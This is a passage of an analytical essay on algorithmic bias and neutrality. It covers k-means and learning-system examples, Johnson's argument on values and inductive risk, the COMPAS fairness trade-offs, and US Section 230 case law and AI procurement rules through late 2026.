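Whether the second row is fairer than the first is debatable, because it cuts travel by 5 kilometres for each of five households but adds 5 kilometres for each of 50 others. The result also depends on how the households are grouped. If the three settlements are three groups, the clinic at 15.9 moves to 15, and clinics at 5 and 20 would do equally well.

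For each row, any exact algorithm puts the clinics in the same places, just as exact shortest-path algorithms return the same distances. So in the narrow sense of "algorithm", the neglect of the five households comes from the objective, not the algorithm. Stinson counts the objective as part of algorithm design, so in that sense the algorithm is biased. Whether the neglect is unfair depends on the task. If the points were colours in a picture that a program was compressing, nobody would be worse off.

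In practice, though, programs usually run k-means as a heuristic, and the algorithm itself can then affect who benefits, even with the same data and objective. The program starts with some centres, assigns every point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until nothing changes. With starting centres at 0 and 10, it places the clinics at 0 and 10.9. With starting centres at 1 and 20, the households at kilometre 10 join the first cluster, and the clinics end up at 5 and 20. The second result gives the five remote households a clinic where they live, but its total squared distance is more than five times as large.

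### Equal accuracy, unequal errors

Training a neural network involves many choices of this kind. Sara Hooker, in *Moving beyond “algorithmic bias is a data problem”*, points out that the length of training can affect how accurate a model is for groups with few examples in the data. One likely reason is that models tend to learn common patterns before rare ones. Techniques for differential privacy can have a similar effect. They add random noise to hide whether a particular person's record was in the data, but this noise can also obscure patterns in a small group's data. Engineers may see both choices as purely technical.

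Hooker also doubts that engineers can solve the problem by repairing the data. According to *Bias in the Machine?*, she argues that they would need to know in advance which sensitive attributes lead to harm and have complete, reliable labels for those attributes. Both are rare in practice. Even with such labels, a model may rely on proxies, such as surnames, which were a proxy for ethnicity in the Toronto schools.

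Overall accuracy can hide these differences. For example, two models that predict whether loan applicants will repay could be tested on 900 people from a majority and 100 from a minority. The first is wrong about 10% of each group, or 90 people in the majority and 10 in the minority. The second is wrong about 60 people in the majority (about 7%) and 40 in the minority (40%). Both models are 90% accurate. An engineer who looks only at that figure has no reason to prefer either, and could end up with the second because of a setting nobody thought about.

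Abeba Birhane's entry on algorithmic bias in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes how training can neglect a minority group. If a loss function weights all errors equally, training can reduce the total most easily by getting the majority right. Engineers who then tune the hyperparameters for overall accuracy may overlook the minority again. Birhane lists the slogan "bias in, bias out" among the field's persistent myths. It is still partly true, since adding examples from the minority would make errors on that group count for more. But an engineer could also do this without adding data, by giving each of those errors more weight in the loss function.

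### Why learning needs assumptions

These examples show that learning systems can contain value judgements, but the philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson argues that they must. She asks whether even an ideal engineer, free from commercial pressure, could build a learning program without values. She sets aside the choice of problem and the social patterns in the data, because everyone agrees that values can enter there.

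Her argument starts with induction. An inductive procedure draws conclusions that go beyond its data, and the data alone never determine which conclusion to draw. If a road took 5 minutes to drive at 7 o'clock, 6 at 8 o'clock and 7 at 9 o'clock, it may take 8 minutes at 10 o'clock because traffic is still building up, or 5 because rush hour is over. Both predictions fit all three observations, so a program needs a further assumption to choose between them. Philosophers call this the underdetermination of theory by evidence.

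Computer scientists have proved similar results. *The Futility of Bias-Free Learning and Search* (2019) shows that without suitable biases, a learning algorithm does no better on average than random guessing. "Bias" here means any built-in preference for some answers over others and does not imply unfairness. For example, a shopper who skips unripe and overripe bananas is biased in this sense, and the bias helps them choose better bananas.

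Assumptions need not be moral or political. Defenders of the value-free ideal accept that science needs assumptions, but they want scientists to rely only on epistemic values, meaning those that help to find the truth. Thomas Kuhn's list of such values consists of accuracy, consistency, breadth of scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. An engineer could try to follow the same list.

Johnson first objects that nobody can cleanly separate epistemic values from social ones, an argument she takes from the philosopher Helen Longino. Kuhn's list includes consistency with accepted theories. Longino argues that if those theories have made women invisible, consistency helps keep them invisible. She adds that there may be good reason to value novelty instead, so the choice between the two is partly political.

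Johnson also gives the example of the sleeping pill Ambien, which US regulators approved in 1992 with the same recommended dose for men and women. Two decades later, researchers found that women had been taking nearly twice as much as they should. Many still had enough of the drug in their bodies the next morning to make driving dangerous. It was simpler to assume that everyone had the same metabolism, but that assumption took men's metabolism as the standard. Johnson concludes that simplicity took on a social value from its context. One could reply that the assumption was false and that concern for accuracy alone would have been enough to reject it, but someone still had to think it worth checking whether women were different.

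### How sure is sure enough?

Johnson's other argument concerns inductive risk, the risk of accepting a wrong conclusion. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that how much evidence a scientist should demand depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, a manufacturer should test seat belt buckles more thoroughly than trouser belt buckles. Johnson applies this to a program that detects people in images. Accuracy of 75% may be acceptable if the program switches on office lights, but a self-driving car needs near-perfect accuracy.

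A short calculation shows where the value judgement enters. Let p be the probability that a shape is a person, M the cost of missing a person and F the cost of a false alarm. Treating the shape as a person has the lower expected cost if

(1 − p)F < pM, which means p > F / (F + M).

If both mistakes are equally bad, the program should brake when p is above 1/2. If missing a person is 999 times as bad as braking for nothing, it should brake when p is above 0.001. The images can help estimate p, but they contain no information on how bad it is to hit a pedestrian. Somebody has to decide that, as with the threshold in the heart-scan program.

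Johnson's main example is COMPAS, a program that US judges use to assess the risk that defendants will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica analysed more than 7,000 cases and found that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. Among defendants who were later arrested again, COMPAS had rated white defendants low risk more often than Black defendants.

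Researchers then proved that three plausible standards of fairness generally can't all hold at once when groups have different rates of reoffending and predictions are imperfect. One is calibration, meaning that the same score corresponds to the same rate of reoffending in every group. For example, 60% of defendants with a high score and 20% of those with a low score might reoffend in each of two groups. The other standards are equal rates of false positives and equal rates of false negatives across groups.

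| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| High score: reoffend / do not | 45 / 30 | 15 / 10 |
| Low score: reoffend / do not | 5 / 20 | 15 / 60 |
| Defendants who reoffend | 50 | 30 |
| False positives among those who do not reoffend | 30 of 50 (60%) | 10 of 70 (14%) |
| False negatives among those who reoffend | 5 of 50 (10%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |

A high score means the same in both groups, but a harmless member of group 1 is about four times as likely to get one. If the designers equalised the error rates, the scores would no longer mean the same in both groups.

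Johnson sees the dispute about COMPAS as an argument about inductive risk. Those who want to equalise false positives stress the harm of mistakenly labelling someone dangerous, especially in a justice system that already burdens Black people more. Defenders of the program reply that judges without it would probably be more biased. Johnson doesn't try to settle the dispute, but argues that both sides appeal to values and that no amount of data about defendants could determine which standard a designer should choose.

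### Could a program just report probabilities?

Someone who wants to keep learning programs value-free can argue that the programs should leave decisions to people. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed in 1956 that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses instead of accepting or rejecting them. Similarly, COMPAS could report a 43% risk and let the judge decide whether that justifies detention. One judge might use the score to set bail and another to offer help that prevents reoffending, so the consequences of an error depend on how the judge uses the score.

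This reply is partly right. Suppose a piece of evidence is three times as common among people who reoffend as among people who don't. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities, then raises an initial 20% probability of reoffending to 43%, and an initial 50% to 75%. Anyone who accepts the inputs has to accept the result. In this respect, updating is more like the additions in Dijkstra's algorithm than like a judgement about a defendant.

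Johnson answers with Rudner's argument that a scientist who reports a probability accepts the hypothesis that it is correct, which can also be a harmful mistake. Johnson adds that scores carry authority and that there is evidence they influence judges' rulings. Defenders of Jeffrey's view reply that holding a degree of confidence isn't the same as accepting a hypothesis. Johnson allows that this may be more plausible for a computer than for a scientist, since a computer can come closer to updating its probabilities perfectly.

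But even if she grants the point, little of machine learning is value-free. Most programs use their probabilities to do something, such as label a picture, reject an application or apply the brakes. The argument about epistemic and social values also still applies to the design choices that produce the probabilities. In the example, somebody had to choose whether to start at 20% or 50%, and which evidence to count.

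### Are all assumptions value judgements?

In *Values in Machine Learning* (2025), Tom Sterkenburg says he thinks Johnson is too quick to infer from underdetermination that values are involved. A chemist who has examined one sample of a salt may infer that all samples have the same crystal form, because crystalline substances generally have one characteristic form. This assumption goes beyond the data about the salt, but it is a belief about crystals, not a moral preference. An engineer can similarly choose a model because it suits the subject. And if nothing can ultimately justify induction, as David Hume argued, moral values can't justify it either.

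Sterkenburg still agrees that engineers can't avoid other kinds of judgement. His example is a neural network that LeCun and colleagues built in 1989 to read handwritten digits. They trained it on postcodes from mail that passed through Buffalo, New York, so somebody had to judge that this handwriting was representative enough. They also minimised squared errors instead of counting misread digits, because their training method needed an error formula that changes smoothly. That reason was practical, but hardly political. If any practical reason makes a design "value-laden", the term covers both mathematical convenience and racial injustice, and critics have to say which they mean.

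The conference abstract *Are algorithms necessarily biased?* goes further and denies that algorithms must contain values. It argues that trying to remove bias would make no sense if bias were unavoidable. This is a weak objection to Johnson, because a program can stop discriminating unfairly and still depend on a judgement about which errors are worse. The abstract's example of causal search algorithms is more interesting. These algorithms start with a graph that links every variable to every other, then use statistical tests to remove links and find the direction of those that remain. Researchers must choose the variables, but the abstract holds that they can do so by scientific rules, such as preferring variables they can manipulate independently.

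Inductive risk seems to be the stronger part of Johnson's case. Sterkenburg's chemist may have no social reason for an assumption about crystals, but a program that acts on uncertain predictions has to treat some mistakes as worse than others, or all as equally bad. The consequences may be small when the program only informs research, but not when it affects bail decisions or braking.

### Why the argument does not reach Dijkstra's algorithm

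Johnson limits her argument to inductive programs and contrasts them with deduction, where true premises guarantee a true conclusion. Dijkstra's algorithm is on the deductive side. In the running example, it follows from the travel times that the shortest trip from S to T takes 11 minutes. No rival answer fits the same data, so no assumption has to fill a gap. There is also no threshold to set, because the algorithm doesn't need to ask how likely 11 is to be correct. (Ties leave a choice of route, but this doesn't come from uncertainty.)

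The mathematical guarantees differ too. Dijkstra's algorithm is correct on every finite graph with nonnegative weights, whereas every learning algorithm does badly in some possible worlds, as Sterkenburg explains. Learning theory can guarantee that a method will probably find nearly the best model in some limited class, given enough data. But a designer has to choose the class, and the standard guarantee assumes that new cases come from the same source as the old ones.

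A navigation app still makes inductive predictions, because nobody knows in advance how long a road will take to drive. Suppose B-T takes 5 minutes on nine days out of ten and 15 minutes on the tenth. If the designer enters the average, 6 minutes, the route through B totals 11 minutes, and Dijkstra's algorithm returns it over the 12-minute route through A. A designer who thinks that arriving late is much worse than arriving early might enter 15 minutes instead. The route through B then totals 20 minutes, and the algorithm returns the route through A. Johnson's argument applies to the choice between 6 and 15 and to the edge weights that Google learned from drivers' trips, but not to the search that follows.

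In the narrow sense, a learning algorithm may be as neutral as Dijkstra's. Once an engineer has fixed the data, the settings and any random numbers, a network's parameters follow as strictly as a route follows from a map. But when Dijkstra's algorithm stops, anyone who wanted the path with the least total edge weight has it. People train a face recogniser on photographs with known names so that it will recognise new faces, and the training data don't determine whether it will.

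## Why does it matter where the bias is located?

The location of the bias can affect what gets repaired, who has to answer for the harm and, in the United States, who can win a lawsuit. A pupil who loses a university place because of a bad formula may not care whether the fault lies in the algorithm, the data or the officials who used it. Hill and Stinson both want institutions to take responsibility, but they disagree about which way of talking about bias helps institutions avoid it.

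### Two opposite excuses

Hill worries that calling an algorithm biased leaves out everyone who developed, marketed, selected, deployed or accepted the system. It also gives them an excuse, because a landlord who turns down an applicant can point to the program's recommendation. Hill thinks the phrase also raises false hopes that more data or more rules will make the algorithm fair, so programmers try to improve it when the better policy may be not to use it. Hill adds that firms of middle-class white men have long hired more middle-class white men, whether a clerk or a program reviewed the applications.

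Stinson worries about the opposite claim, that algorithms can't be biased. Researchers who believe it have less reason to look for faults in algorithms, and an institution can pass off a biased procedure as neutral because it is mathematical and fairly complex. Stinson thinks this happened with the 2020 A-level grades. Stinson also cites Stanford Hospital, whose first round of Covid vaccinations left out residents (doctors in training) who worked directly with Covid patients but included senior staff who saw no patients. The hospital's trustees blamed "the algorithm".

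The Stanford case supports Hill at least as well as Stinson. The hospital blamed its algorithm rather than defending it as neutral, which is the excuse Hill describes. The A-level case produced both excuses. After the protests, Prime Minister Boris Johnson told pupils that a "mutant algorithm" had almost derailed their grades. Banning either phrase would therefore not stop an institution that wants to avoid blame.

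The other half of each argument is weaker. Stinson offers no direct evidence that belief in neutrality slows research, and reports that specialists in search and recommendation find it "utterly uncontroversial" that their algorithms have statistical biases. Hill's distrust of technical cures is too sweeping, since changing the k-means objective does move a clinic closer to the remote households. But someone still has to decide that those households should count for more, and Hill is right that no program can take over that decision.

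### Where a bias is and who answers for it

Stinson separates two questions that people in this debate conflate: where in a system a bias is located, and who, if anyone, is morally or legally responsible for it. Street Bump, an app that used drivers' phones to report bumps in the road, shows why the questions differ. Suppose two districts have 100 potholes each, and drivers with the app hit 60 in the richer district and 20 in the poorer one. The richer district then gets three times as many entries on the repair list, although every report is accurate and the program counts the reports correctly.

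The bias arises when the data is collected, so that is where to correct it, for instance by sending inspectors to districts with few phones. But knowing where the bias is doesn't settle whether anyone behaved badly. Stinson treats Street Bump as an accident, but according to a 2014 White House report on big data, Boston and the developers saw the problem before the launch and gave the app first to road inspectors, who covered the whole city. A city that saw the same problem and ignored it would deserve blame, even though the bias would be in the same place.

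To grade responsibility, Stinson borrows a distinction from the philosopher Heather Douglas. People are reckless if they knowingly create an unreasonable risk, and negligent if they are unaware of a risk they should have known about. Stinson's cases can be sorted roughly like this:

| Case | Where the bias is | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Online classes in Toronto | Using alphabetical order for this task | The school boards, if they should have foreseen the delay, which is hard to say |
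| A program meant to recognise criminals by their faces | The choice of problem | Its creators, who were negligent because the failings of such research were well known |
| Face recognition that is less accurate for Black women | The training data | Perhaps no individual, because the causes include who works in the field |
| YouTube recommendations that maximise viewing time and clicks | The design of the algorithm | Apparently nobody at first, but the company was slow to act once it knew of the harm |

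In the YouTube case, the developers' responsibility changed even though the bias stayed in the same place. Stinson argues that maximising engagement put the interests of shareholders above those of users and society. There is no evidence that the developers expected it to lead viewers to more radical videos, but they no longer had that excuse once they found out that it did.

Separating where a bias is located from who is to blame for it reconciles most of the two worries. Someone can say that a bias is in the algorithm's design, where researchers can examine it, and still blame the managers who approved the design. Hill could accept this in different terms, since Hill's list of things that are "up to people" includes the programmed ranking. The two questions are connected in practice, because finding where the bias is located also helps to show who could have changed it. Stinson and Hill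 still disagree about remedies. Stinson wants better algorithms as well as better data and conduct, while Hill fears that the search for better algorithms will crowd out improvements to data and conduct.

### "Neutral tools" in American law

The French routing rules apply to navigation services whether or not their algorithms are neutral, but in American lawsuits against online platforms, neutrality can help decide the case. Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, courts may not treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If a user posts a libel on Facebook, the victim can sue the user but generally not Facebook.

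Section 230 does not protect a service from liability for content that the service itself helped to develop. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, applied this limit in 2008 to Roommates.com, a site for finding flatmates. The site required users to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and used the answers to filter matches. The court held that Section 230 didn't protect this, because the site had contributed to the alleged housing discrimination. Section 230 did protect the site from liability for what users wrote in a blank box for additional comments, even when the comments were discriminatory. Services that merely provide "neutral tools" keep their protection.

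"Neutral" here means that the tool works the same way for lawful and unlawful content. This is close to relabelling invariance, with posts in place of vertices. Neutrality in this sense doesn't cover the tool's effects or why the company chose it.

The Supreme Court discussed this idea in February 2023 in *Gonzalez v. Google*. ISIS gunmen had killed Nohemi Gonzalez, an American student, in Paris in 2015, and her family argued that YouTube had helped ISIS by recommending its videos. Justice Clarence Thomas said that a viewer interested in pilaf from Uzbekistan doesn't want pilaf from Louisiana. He asked whether the case was about "the neutral application of an algorithm that works generically for pilaf" and similarly for ISIS videos, or about something different (Tech Policy Press, *Transcript Gonzalez v Google Oral Argument*). The family's lawyer, Eric Schnapper, conceded that YouTube applied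 its algorithm neutrally to every subject (Rucker, 2023). Chief Justice John Roberts thought this made it harder to argue that YouTube had selected or recommended the videos.

In May 2023 the Court left open whether Section 230 protects recommendations, because the family's complaint seemed to fail anyway for reasons the Court gave the same day in a related case, *Twitter v. Taamneh*. There the Court unanimously held that platforms had not aided an ISIS attack merely by hosting and recommending the group's content. Thomas, who wrote the opinion, described the algorithms as "agnostic" about the nature of the content.

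This is a sensible use of neutrality, because aiding an attack requires some conscious participation in it. A phone company that serves all customers alike isn't taking part in one customer's crime. Equal treatment is a much weaker answer to a complaint about careless design, since a car with bad brakes is equally dangerous for every driver.

### A recipe and a rumour

In the Ninth Circuit case *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms* (2026), two Rohingya women complained about Facebook's design. They argued that its 2009 algorithm boosted posts that provoked strong reactions and so helped incite violence against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in Myanmar. In the opinion's example, a user posts a recipe for fish curry and a false story about a Rohingya conspiracy. The false story gets more likes, shares and angry comments, so more people see it, and the user learns to write more posts like it.

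Some invented numbers show how a neutral rule can do this. Suppose Facebook shows each post to 1,000 people on the first day, and on each later day to ten people for every reaction it got the day before. If 2% of viewers react to the recipe, it reaches 200 people on the second day and 40 on the third. If 10% react to the conspiracy story, it reaches 1,000 people every day. The rule never uses the text of a post, so if the two posts swapped reactions, they would also swap audiences.

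The Ninth Circuit ruled for Meta in April 2026. Under its precedents, matching users with content is part of publishing, even if the users didn't ask for that content. It also held that Meta had not helped develop the posts, because the likes and other rewards were neutral "on [their] face" and the women had not plausibly alleged that the algorithm treated anti-Rohingya posts differently from others.

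The algorithm may well have been neutral in this sense, but not in every sense. Under Phillips-Brown's definition, its neutrality depends on Facebook's aim. If Facebook aimed to maximise engagement, no outside value needed to affect the ranking. If it aimed to show people what they would find most worthwhile, advertising revenue was an outside value that affected the ranking.

The court applied the same reasoning to a simpler algorithm in 2025. The dating app Grindr matched users who were near each other, and a minor sued because it had matched him with adult men who abused him. The court called the matching function "content neutral". Like Dijkstra's algorithm, a rule that finds the nearest people uses only distance. The boy complained that the company should have made the matching account for age too.

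### Is a recommendation the platform's own speech?

All three judges in the Rohingya case thought their court's precedents protect platforms too broadly. Judge Marsha Berzon, joined by Judge William Fletcher, would limit "publishing" to traditional decisions such as whether to publish, withdraw or alter content. Judge Ryan Nelson, who wrote the main opinion, would return to the older legal distinction between publishers and distributors. Forster, Parker and colleagues (2026) explain in *Section 230 is starting to show its cracks* that Nelson would still protect "primitive" algorithms that are not tailored to individual users, such as Facebook's in 2009, while Berzon would not. Neither would protect modern personalised recommendations, so a personalised algorithm could treat pilaf and ISIS videos alike and still be unprotected under either approach.

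The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania and neighbouring states, had already gone further. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a mother whose ten-year-old daughter died attempting a dangerous "challenge" sued TikTok for recommending videos of it to the girl. The court relied on *Moody v. NetChoice*, in which the Supreme Court had held earlier that year that platforms make "expressive choices" when they decide what to display and in what order. The Third Circuit reasoned that if a recommendation is the platform's own speech under the First Amendment, it isn't information from somebody else, so Section 230 doesn't cover it.

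This reasoning treats the ranking as an expression of the company's judgement, which brings it closer to the test of whether designers with different values would design a system differently. Calvert (2026), in *The First Amendment, Algorithms, and Section 230*, objects that the reasoning confuses two areas of law, because a right to arrange other people's videos doesn't turn each video into the platform's own speech. Calvert adds that platforms can't prioritise content at their scale without algorithms. The objection is fair when the harm comes from a video's content, but less convincing when the complaint is that the company chose to send that video to a child.

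In *Moody*, the Supreme Court said it was not dealing with feeds that respond only to users' behaviour, without any content standards of the platform's own. A company that insists its algorithm just gives people what they seem to want may therefore weaken its claim to be expressing anything.

Most courts have not followed the Third Circuit. The Fourth Circuit held that Section 230 protected Meta from a claim over white supremacist content that Facebook had allegedly recommended to Dylann Roof before the 2015 Charleston massacre (Walker, 2026). A New York appeals court ruled the same way in 2025, in lawsuits over the racist killing of ten Black people at a Buffalo supermarket in 2022. According to Cahill's *N.Y. Appellate Court Holds That Section 230 and First Amendment Protect Social* (2025), the court held that both Section 230 and the First Amendment protected the recommendations, and that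 any other ruling would "result in the end of the Internet as we know it".

### The position in late 2026

New York's highest court upheld the dismissal of the Buffalo lawsuits on 23 November 2026, by four votes to three, but mostly for a different reason. The court applied Section 230 only to Amazon, Twitch, Discord and 4chan, because the plaintiffs didn't say in their complaints what was addictive about those services (Goldman, 2026, *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting*). For Meta, Google and Reddit, it held that the gunman's actions were too extraordinary to be a foreseeable result of how the companies had designed their platforms. The dissenters would have let the case continue, and noted that the gunman had called himself an online "addict" in his diary (Peltz, 2026, *Social media firms not liable for the 2022 Buffalo mass shooting*).

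The majority limited this reasoning to cases in which the alleged addiction harmed the gunman rather than the plaintiffs directly. Judge Caitlin Halligan, whose vote decided the case, agreed with the dissenters that the plaintiffs had properly alleged wrongful design of the platforms to be addictive, so four of the seven judges accepted that part of the claim. A young user who sues over their own addiction may do better, and showing that the algorithm is equally addictive for every topic wouldn't help the company much.

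The Ninth Circuit's precedents still stand. The Rohingya plaintiffs asked the full court to rehear their case, and Law360's *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling* reported in June that Meta opposed the request. On 3 November, the Ninth Circuit again held, in *Doe v. Facebook, Inc* (2026), that Section 230 bars a claim over Instagram's recommendations, this time from a victim of sex trafficking, and that *Moody* had not changed the rule. The decision is unpublished, so it doesn't bind later panels.

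Platforms have lost some procedural protection. In August the same court ruled that Meta couldn't immediately appeal a decision denying it protection in litigation over social media addiction. Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins* explains that Section 230 can be a defence against liability but isn't an immunity from being sued. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, warns that small services can't afford long lawsuits as Meta can, and may remove users' posts to avoid them. The Supreme Court hasn't yet resolved the conflict between the Third Circuit and the others.

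### Neutral models for the US government

The federal government also uses "neutral" as a condition for buying AI. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, under which agencies should buy only large language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The order calls for "neutral, nonpartisan tools" and gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of a dogma they must not favour. Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. In guidance issued in December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to put these requirements into their contracts and update their purchasing policies by March 2026. The order doesn't ban other models, but a company that ignores it can lose government business.

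The order makes a different demand from the one in the platform cases. A language model could process every question by the same calculation and still give partisan answers, so equal treatment of inputs isn't enough. The order is closer to Phillips-Brown's definition, with truthful answers as the aim and ideology as the external value, and it faces the same difficulty as a neutral search engine. A short summary of a president's record has to divide its space among the economy, civil rights and foreign wars. Every sentence can be true under many different divisions, and the decisions of the people who train the model will favour one of them.
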